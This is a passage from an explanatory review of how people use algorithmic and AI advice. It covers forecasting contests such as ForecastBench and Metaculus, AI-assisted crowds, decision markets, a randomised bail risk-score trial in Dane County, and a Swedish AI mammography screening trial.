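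Doctors' first answers may be more useful to the hospital than to the doctors themselves. If doctors judge 80% of heart sounds correctly on their own, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree with a 90% accurate AI on 26% of sounds (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, they will disagree on half. One doctor might not notice the change over a few dozen patients, but a hospital that recorded everyone's first answers could detect it. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such failures.

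### Advice that fits a stereotype

People who keep control of a decision can also use the advice unfairly. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't. Three experiments in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants in all, separated selective adherence from automation bias.

In the first experiment, participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This test was stricter than those in the medical experiments. Neither the heart-sound study nor the mammogram study included a colleague for comparison, so they can't show whether a doctor who accepted a machine's wrong answer would have accepted the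 same answer from a senior colleague.

The second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment, with civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm that Dutch authorities had used in childcare-benefit cases, and the scandal may have made the civil servants unusually alert to the danger of discrimination.

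Selective adherence can make decisions unfair even when the algorithm treats everyone alike. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 10 of 100 minority teachers and 10 of 100 others, so a check of its error rates would find no disparity. If head teachers reject only two of the wrong predictions about minority teachers but five of those about the others, the algorithm's mistakes harm eight minority teachers and five others.

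*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers in an experiment with a mock crime-prediction system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers would probably reject a bad recommendation that seemed wrong to them, but also a good one that contradicted a prejudice, so even a fair program would do little to correct their biases.

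## Forecasting contests and AI-assisted forecasters

In a forecasting contest, people and programs give probabilities for future events, such as a cut in interest rates, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Contests are a good way to test language models because the answers don't exist yet and so can't leak into training data, whereas a model tested on past events may have read about the outcomes in training. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that such leaks take many forms and make it hard to trust claims that models match human forecasters.

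### ForecastBench

The ForecastBench contest began in 2024. Karger et al. (*ForecastBench*) compared language models, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments). On 200 questions, the superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001).

By July 2026 the superforecasters' lead over AI systems had gone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs the contest, found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system, the best of the AI systems, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

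Half of the overall score comes from dataset questions, which a program generates from databases of share prices, temperatures and the like. The other half comes from market questions, which the organisers take from public forecasting platforms. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, describe how the contest converts Brier scores to a scale on which higher is better:

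Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Someone who always answers 50% scores 50% on the index, and a perfect forecaster scores 100%. The index is not the share of questions a forecaster gets right. A person who gave a 51% chance to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would favor the correct outcome every time but score only 51%.

On a single question, forecasters can raise their expected index by exaggerating. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect an index of 58% by saying so and 70% by claiming to be certain. Kučinskas and colleagues had written that honesty always gave the best expected index, and the Forecasting Research Institute later conceded the error. The rankings stay the same, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

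Entrants answer different questions, so the contest also adjusts for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the contest's code and data, explains the adjustment for market questions. ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the entrant's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so the difference is −0.0173. The contest then adds the market's average over all questions, 0.0769, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of 0.0596 and an index of 75.6%, compared with 76.6% for Cassi's system.

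Entrants can see an earlier market price before they answer, and copying that price would score about 70.9%. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for making 527 comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 68.1% with the price and 51.5% without it. A good score on these questions therefore depends heavily on having a market to consult, which most officials who need a forecast don't have.

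Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The AI systems have since improved and answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier research found teams do better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that developers can now study the databases behind the dataset questions, which the superforecasters saw for the first time in 2024.

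Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the old baseline among its own caveats. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Its July results support only parity with skilled individuals who spent limited time on each question, and a well-organised team might still do better.

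### Professionals against bots

Good Judgment pointed to the forecasting platform Metaculus, which collects new human forecasts for each contest and had reported large leads for its professionals over bots. Those leads have since almost disappeared. In the summer 2026 contest, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

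For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. If the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the event doesn't happen, the formula instead uses the probability each team gave to it not happening. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

This rule penalizes misplaced confidence more than the Brier score does. Suppose the professionals give an event a 2% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens. The bots lose 69 points, enough to cancel a small lead on dozens of other questions, but their Brier score is only 0.02 worse than the professionals'.

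| Contest | Bots' average score | Equivalent forecast if professionals gave the actual outcome 50% | Significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | No |

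The bots were further behind in mid-2025 than in 2024, but had nearly caught up by spring 2026. The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because scores varied so much between questions that a true lead of about six points for either side would also be consistent with the result.

Four individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the open Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people.

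Metaculus's design addresses part of Good Judgment's complaint. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers. But the questions concerned events at most a few months away, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. These contests provide little evidence about forecasts many years ahead, or about what a particular defendant or patient will do.

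### People with an AI assistant

If a program forecasts about as well as the best people, most other people should gain by consulting it. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 online participants six questions about future events and a language model to consult. One group used a version instructed to follow good forecasting practice, such as breaking a problem into parts. Another used one instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

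Participants with either of the stronger assistants were between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group. The deliberately poor assistant may have helped because it could still supply relevant facts and a rough starting estimate. When Schoenegger and colleagues left out one question with extreme results, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the poor one. However, they chose that analysis after seeing the data. Because the experiment compared people who had different assistants, it is evidence of augmentation, not of complementarity.

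A much smaller study did include forecasts made by AI alone. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, recruited 78 people in Berkeley, California, to forecast events that others were betting real money on at Polymarket, a prediction market. They worked in teams of three, some with a language model and some without, but each person entered a separate forecast. Ming later sorted the people who had a model into three groups by how they had used it.

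| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's price | – | 0.035 |

The best group's average error was slightly higher than the market's, though Ming concludes that the group matched or beat the market. Its members scored higher than other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives, but this evidence about who works well with AI rests on nine people. Ming also did not assign the styles at random, so people who were already better forecasters may have used the model differently.

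Some of the other figures are puzzling. People who really adopted the models' answers should have scored about as well as the models, but this group did worse than even the weakest model, which scored 0.071. Those who checked their own guesses would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, hardly better than the people without it and far worse than the models alone. Ming describes the study as a pilot and plans a larger one.

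Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found that no crowd or human–AI team forecast better than the best model alone. They took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and asked people and models which project in each pair would raise more. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. The best human forecaster, among 346 managers and three trained investors, got about 60% right.

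The managers saw the same information as the models and were much less accurate, so in those conditions the right weight on a human estimate may be close to zero. The best model is also a hard benchmark to beat, because Csaszar and colleagues could identify it only after the projects had closed. A company choosing a model in advance might pick a worse one, and combining several forecasts would offer some protection against that.

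Prediction markets can combine forecasts without asking anyone to weigh a machine's advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside programs trained on 402 earlier replication attempts. The people and programs traded on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. People could trade against a price they thought was wrong and otherwise mostly leave it alone, although they had to make at least three trades to be paid. The mixed markets did at least as well as program-only markets in four of six fields, but worse in marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so luck could easily have affected which fields did well.

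### When everyone consults the same machine

Advice that makes each forecaster more accurate can make their average less accurate. Suppose ten forecasters and a program all have an error variance of 1, and their errors are unrelated. Each forecaster is most accurate if she averages her own estimate with the program's. Doing so cuts her error variance to 0.5, but if all ten do it, the error variance of their average rises from 0.1 to 0.275 because they all share the program's error.

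| Forecast | Error variance |
|---|---|
| One forecaster alone | 1 |
| One forecaster averaged with the program | 0.5 |
| Average of ten forecasters without the program | 0.1 |
| Average of ten forecasters who each used the program | 0.275 |
| Average of all eleven original estimates | 0.09 |

When ten people average their estimates, their independent errors largely cancel. But once all ten have used the program, its forecast makes up half of the average, and its error doesn't cancel. The error variance of the group's average almost triples, even though each person's own error variance is halved.

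*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, proposes a correction that uses people's estimates from before they saw the advice. Suppose the ten estimates in the example average 100 at first and 110 after revision. Since each person moved halfway towards the program's forecast, that forecast must have been 120. Counting the program once among eleven forecasters gives about 101.8, so the organiser should move the crowd's forecast most of the way back towards the first average. If people had given a very accurate program too little weight, the organiser should instead move the forecast further from the first average. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the assisted crowd, the unassisted crowd and the AI alone.

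Chakravorti and colleagues describe an experiment by Fügener and others in which AI advice improved individuals' performance but harmed the crowd's. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for such harm and found no consistent evidence of it. The harm should be small when the program is far more accurate than the people, because their independent estimates then add little.

Consulting different models may not restore much independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts cuts the error variance by 67% if their errors are independent, but by only 15% if the correlation is 0.77.

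Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in earlier research. This may overstate the difference, because part of the 0.77 may come from luck, as with the 0.96 that Byun and Wilder found on ForecastBench. The models are also old. Still, Metaculus's summer results suggest that adding more bots doesn't solve the problem. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the top ten's −0.26. Many of the extra bots were presumably worse forecasters.

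Spiro also checked whether human forecasts on Metaculus had moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had, but Spiro found no clear influence from the models after accounting for the forecasts' movement towards the truth. With 179 questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters, who may be less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

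### Managers who adjust demand forecasts

Companies were combining software forecasts with human judgment long before language models existed. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts of product demand at four companies. Software produced a first forecast, and planners could adjust it for anything unusual they expected.

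The changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies, a better record than Grove and Meehl's argument against overrides would suggest. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. One likely reason is that a planner makes a large change when she knows something specific, such as that a big customer has cancelled, and a small one when she just feels that the figure looks wrong. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering one, and more often moved it in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

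More recent field studies have found mixed results on when people help. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a large retail experiment by Revilla and others in which automated forecasts did best for the near future in uncertain conditions, while human involvement improved longer-range forecasts in stable conditions. They also cite research that found human judgment essential in rare or unexpected situations. These findings are compatible if the uncertainty in the retail experiment was mostly random variation in sales, which a manager can't foresee, and the rare situations were events she could know about.

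Better forecasts do not guarantee better results. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a study of bakeries by Fahse and others in which AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. This may be because running out of bread costs more than throwing some away. Suppose a loaf costs £1 to bake and sells for £3. An extra loaf gains £2 if it sells and loses £1 if it doesn't. By the threshold formula used for nurse visits, it is worth baking when its chance of selling exceeds 1/(2 + 1), or one third.

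If a bakery bakes only as many loaves as the median forecast, one more loaf would have an even chance of selling, and demand exceeds supply on about half of all days. Staff who regularly bake more than they expect to sell may look like poor forecasters but be making sensible decisions. The bakeries lost money overall if the profit on missed sales was greater than the savings on waste.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

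A board considering a new chief executive wants to know what would happen to the company with and without the change. The economist Robin Hanson proposed getting such estimates from decision markets, in works including *Decision Markets* (1999). In one market, bets on the company's future share price count only if the board replaces the chief executive. In another, they count only if it keeps her. The board compares the two prices before deciding, and the organisers refund all bets in the market whose condition isn't met. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), Hanson extended the idea to governments, which would adopt policies when market prices indicated that they would raise an agreed measure of national welfare.

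Each price is a conditional forecast, an estimate of the outcome given that the board takes a particular action. It may differ from what would happen if the board simply imposed that action. Suppose the company is equally likely to be sound or in trouble, and only the board has seen the accounts that show which.

| Company's condition | Future share price if board keeps her | Future share price if board replaces her | Chance that board replaces her |
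|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £100 | £105 | 20% |
| In trouble | £50 | £65 | 80% |

Replacing her raises the share price in both cases, by £10 on average. But traders know that the board is more likely to replace her if the accounts are bad. If the board replaces her, there is an 80% chance that the company is in trouble, so the price in that market should be 0.2 × £105 + 0.8 × £65 = £73. If it keeps her, the chance is only 20%, so the price in the other market should be 0.8 × £100 + 0.2 × £50 = £90. Both prices are accurate forecasts, and a trader who bet on different figures would lose money on average. But a board that took the £17 gap as the effect of replacing her would wrongly conclude that replacing her lowers the share price.

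The same ambiguity arises when a manager asks a person or a language model how the share price will do "if the board replaces her". To score well, a forecaster should allow for what the replacement would reveal about the company, but a board that has already seen the accounts needs an estimate that leaves this out.

Publishing the accounts would remove the distortion in this example, because traders would learn nothing new about the company from the board's decision. The board could also promise to follow the market whatever the accounts showed, but it would give up its final authority and ignore what it knows. Another remedy is to decide some cases by coin toss and count only the bets on those cases. The prices would then be £85 and £75, and the £10 gap would be the true average effect. Few boards would choose a chief executive that way. A chain of shops could easily randomise its price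 promotions, but it could then measure their effect directly by comparing sales in shops that ran them and shops that didn't.

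## A randomised trial with a bail judge

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of a risk score at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. It uses 1,891 cases to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score's advice, and the score alone. Unlike participants in most laboratory experiments, a judge at a bail hearing can learn facts that the score doesn't include, and a mistake can jail someone needlessly or leave someone free to commit a crime.

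### The score and the trial

The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, scientists funded by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed it from past criminal records. It uses nine facts about a person's criminal history, together with age, but not race or sex. It grades the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags some people as likely to have a new arrest for violence.

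Imai's (2025) slides for a talk also called *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* list the points for each fact. The table shows the result for a 21-year-old arrested for theft.

| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
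| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **No flag** |

A fixed formula turns these results into a recommendation for either cash bail, where the person must deposit money to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In an earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain that the formula also reflects how much misconduct a county will tolerate. The recommendation therefore contains a value judgment as well as a forecast.

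The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A computer calculated the PSA for every case, and the judge saw it in a randomly chosen half of them. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, the judge was in fact a court commissioner, who could ignore the recommendation. Imai notes that the commissioner might also have a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, or hear from the defence about the person's job and family.

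PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official said it was "a close call", followed the PSA's recommendation and ordered a signature bond.

### Mistakes that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond given to someone who is then arrested again. A false positive is cash bail set for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond.

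Nobody can observe a false positive directly, because nobody sees what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. It can make a harsh judge look accurate, because a judge who demanded cash bail from almost everyone would have very few false negatives, and no record would show the many false positives.

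Randomisation lets researchers measure the change in false positives without knowing how many there are. In an invented example, one group of 1,000 hearings takes place without the advice and another group of 1,000 takes place with it.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negative) | 200 | 190 | −10 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest (true negative) | 500 | 470 | −30 |
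| Cash bail, would have had no new arrest (false positive) | N − 500 | N − 470 | +30 |
| **Total mistakes** | | | **+20** |

N is the number of people in each group who would have no new arrest if they all got signature bonds. It is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance determined which hearings had the advice. If N is 600, false positives rise from 100 to 130. If N is 700, they rise from 200 to 230. Either way they rise by 30, which equals the fall in true negatives.

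Whether the advice did harm in this example depends on how bad each mistake is. If a false positive (needless cash bail) is ℓ times as bad as a false negative (a new arrest), the total harm changes by 30ℓ − 10. It rises by 20 if the two are equally bad. If a new arrest is more than three times as bad as needless cash bail, the total harm falls and the advice is an improvement.

This method needs no assumption about how the judge decided, so it still works if the judge relied on unrecorded information. It does require that showing the judge the advice affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision. The official in the PBS hearing mentioned the PSA in open court, which could have influenced the man's later behaviour, though probably not by much.

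### What the advice changed

The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30.1%) when the judge could not see the recommendation, and in 232 of 948 cases (24.5%) when the judge could. The advice therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 9.5.

The same counts show that the advice moved the judge in both directions.

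| PSA recommendation | Judge demanded cash bail, advice hidden | Judge demanded cash bail, advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

The advice changed which defendants had to pay bail more than it changed how many did. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or total mistakes, either overall or in any group defined by race or sex. They also found no clear evidence that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it correctly.

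The intervals appear only in a chart, but the counts in Imai's slides allow a rough calculation. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell by 1.07 percentage points, from 211 of 943 cases to 202 of 948. Signature bonds with no new arrest rose by 0.67 points, from 494 to 503, so false positives fell by 0.67. The two kinds of mistake together fell by 1.74 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 9.0 to a rise of 5.5.

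The paper's own estimates will differ somewhat because they adjust for age, charges and criminal record, and because the paper reports new arrests in 25% of cases, compared with 28% in the slides. Still, with an interval of roughly this width, the advice could have prevented or caused several mistakes in every hundred hearings, so the trial did not show it to be useless.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases where showing the advice helped most. The best simple rule they found was to show it only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both other risks. They estimated that this rule would prevent about one mistake per hundred cases, compared with never showing the advice.

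### The score without the judge

The score never made a decision by itself in the trial, so researchers can only put limits on how well it would have done. When the judge and the score agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the comparison depends only on the cases in which they disagree. If they disagree in 300 of 1,000 hearings held without the advice, the comparison depends on those 300.

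- *The score favours cash bail and the judge orders a signature bond (200 cases):* 60 of these people have a new arrest. The score would have been wrong about the other 140 and the judge was wrong about the 60, so the score makes 80 more mistakes.
- *The score favours a signature bond and the judge demands cash bail (100 cases):* nobody knows how many of these people would have had a new arrest on a signature bond. If all of them would, the score makes 100 more mistakes than the judge. If none would, it makes 100 fewer.

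Overall, then, the score makes somewhere between 20 fewer and 180 more mistakes than the judge.

The hearings with the advice narrow this range. Suppose the score favours signature bonds for 600 people in each group. Without the advice, the judge orders them for 500 people, of whom 100 have a new arrest and 400 do not. With the advice, the judge orders them for 540, of whom 110 have a new arrest and 430 do not. The two sets of 600 should be alike, so if everyone in either set got a signature bond, at least 110 would have a new arrest and at least 430 would not. Without the advice, there are 100 people whose outcome on a signature bond is unknown, so at least 10 of them would have a new arrest and at least 30 would not. The score therefore makes between 0 and 120 more mistakes than the judge.

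Here too, the comparison depends on how the two errors are weighted. If needless cash bail is twice as bad as a new arrest, the score does worse than the judge across that whole range. If it is half as bad, either the score or the judge could be better.

In the real data, following the score alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, with no clear difference in false negatives. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge was clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest. By the threshold formula, someone who put the ratio at exactly 1.78 would demand cash bail only when the risk of a new arrest exceeded 1.78/(1 + 1.78), or 64%.

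For anyone who gives new arrests more weight than that, the overall comparison between the score and the judge was inconclusive. The score was not clearly better than the judge at any ratio of weights between 0.01 and 100 for the two kinds of mistake. Among non-white people, the score made significantly more mistakes than the judge even when both kinds counted equally.

In Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 version, the judge was clearly better than the score if needless cash bail was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent arrest. The low figure for violence is weaker support for the judge than it seems, because it owes much to how rare such arrests are. If about 5% of people would have one, demanding cash bail from nobody would be wrong about 5% of the time, while demanding it from 25% of people would be wrong at least 20% of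 the time. Counting both kinds of mistake equally therefore favours leniency, and the judge was more lenient than the score. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as needless cash bail would still not know whether to prefer the judge or the score.

The comparison tests the PSA's cut-off for recommending cash bail as much as its forecasts. If the PSA ranks people well but recommends cash bail too readily, the county could keep the scores and change the formula. The same data could test a formula with a stricter cut-off, because the method works for any rule that a computer can apply to the records.

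Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to test Llama 3, a language model from Meta, which was given the same facts as the PSA and had to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge and would have caused substantially more needless cash bail in every group. But its instructions were to require cash bail if the risks were "too high", with no figure given, so the harshness may have come from a low threshold rather than bad forecasts. Llama 3 is also far behind current models. A newer one might forecast better from the same facts, but it would still lack the information the defence had given the judge.

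Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments suggest that advice helps most when the person is better than the program. The Dane County judge was better than the program at avoiding needless cash bail, yet the trial found no clear gain from the advice.

### Interim data and one kind of correctness

The 1,891 cases are only about 40% of those in the trial. According to the page for *aihuman*, the researchers' software package, the underlying data cover half of the planned follow-up period and serve "only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions". The 2025 paper uses a slightly updated version of these data and also describes its results as an illustration, although its abstract presents them as findings. In January 2024, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) gave the county a summary of a final report on the whole trial, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation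 of the PSA-DMF*. The interim figures therefore do not settle what effect the PSA has, even in Dane County, and other courts have different judges, defendants and bail rules.

A deeper limitation is that the study judges each decision only by what the person would have done on a signature bond. If someone would be arrested again whatever the judge decided, cash bail counts as correct even though it prevents nothing. This seems to be common in Imai's data, where 110 of the 481 people who got cash bail were arrested again anyway, some presumably after paying and going free. The measure therefore has the same weakness as a risk score, because it depends on the person's risk and not on the effect of the decision.

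Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this. A fuller analysis would distinguish between people who would avoid a new arrest only if given cash bail and people for whom cash bail would make no difference, but that requires stronger assumptions.

### Seeing the advice again and again

The study also assumes that the advice in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. The researchers used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible, but the same judge still saw the PSA in about half of all hearings for two and a half years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows how much this could matter by separating the immediate effect of first seeing advice from the habituation effect, the further change that comes from seeing it repeatedly.

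Suppose a judge receives advice that is right 80% of the time. Seeing it for the first time makes the judge 5 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and seeing it in every case eventually adds another 10 points through habit. Each extra point of agreement raises accuracy by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, so advice in every case would eventually raise accuracy by 15 × 0.6 = 9 points. In a trial that shows the advice in half of cases, habit adds only 5 points instead of 10. Agreement therefore rises by 10 points in total, and the measured gain in accuracy is 10 × 0.6 = 6 points.

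In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, the long-run error in the trial's estimate is

−(1 − p)(2a − 1)β

Here p is the share of cases with advice, a is the advice's accuracy and β is the full strength of the habit. In the example, this gives −0.5 × 0.6 × 10, or −3 points. If the advice were right less than half the time, the trial would instead understate the harm the advice does.

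They also model judges who lose trust in the advice as they see its mistakes, and judges who gradually learn when it is right. The results below use the same starting figures and a habit of up to 10 points.

| How the judge changes | Long-run gain with advice in every case | Gain the trial would report |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees more with all advice | 9 points | 6 points |
| Agrees less after seeing mistakes | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
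| Learns when the advice is right | 13 points | 8 points |

These models assume that the habit disappears whenever the advice is hidden, but it may have persisted in Dane County. The PSA is a short list of points, and a judge who had seen hundreds of results could have begun to apply similar reasoning in the other hearings. That would have made the two halves of the trial more alike and made any effect, good or bad, look smaller. Wang and Baiocchi call a lasting change in unaided decisions a skilling effect, which can be negative if people come to depend on the advice and do worse without it.

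An earlier analysis of the Dane County data tested for influence between cases and found none, with the caveat that the test might have been too weak to detect it. The problem is widespread. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

They propose randomising people instead of cases. Some officials would always see the advice, some would never see it, and others would start or stop at different dates. Comparing these groups would separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects. But officials differ, so the design needs many of them. In a simulation of growing automation bias with a habituation effect of 10 points, the design needed at least about 833 officials to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising cases did. That is far more than one county court employs.

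When the trial ended, Dane County moved to printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, an arrangement it had not tested. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that this would start on 3 January 2020.

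## Field trials in medicine, child protection and student aid

The Dane County trial followed one court commissioner and showed no clear gain from the advice. Other trials have tested decision aids with radiologists, clinic staff and social workers, who used them in their ordinary jobs and kept the final decision. An experiment with student aid instead tested whether to direct help by students' predicted risk or by the estimated effect of the help.

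### Reading mammograms

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI program could take over part of that work. It randomly assigned 105,915 women, about half to AI-supported reading and half to the usual two readers (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

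The program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University says the program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. Sorting the mammograms this way cut the number of readings by 44%, which means about 88% of mammograms went to a single radiologist.

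*Augmentation or erosion?* brings together the trial's results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

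False alarms were equally common in the two groups. Interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not catch and that are found before the next screening, were 12% less common with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The result still met the trial's main aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not worse than the usual method by more than a margin set in advance.

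Some of the higher sensitivity may come from finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings (interval cancers). The two groups should have started with the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would not have come to light before the next round. Some were probably caught a round early, which could save lives, but any harmless ones would have led to needless treatment. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89), which is encouraging.

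The trial had no machine-alone arm, so it can show augmentation but not complementarity. It also can't separate the effects of sorting mammograms by risk from those of marking suspicious areas. Removing a second reader can't by itself reveal more cancers, so the extra detection presumably came from the marks, or from radiologists taking more care over mammograms they knew to be high-risk. The sorting could even have caused some cancers to be missed. When researchers ran the version used in MASAI on past mammograms, it gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the rest would have gone to one radiologist. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%.

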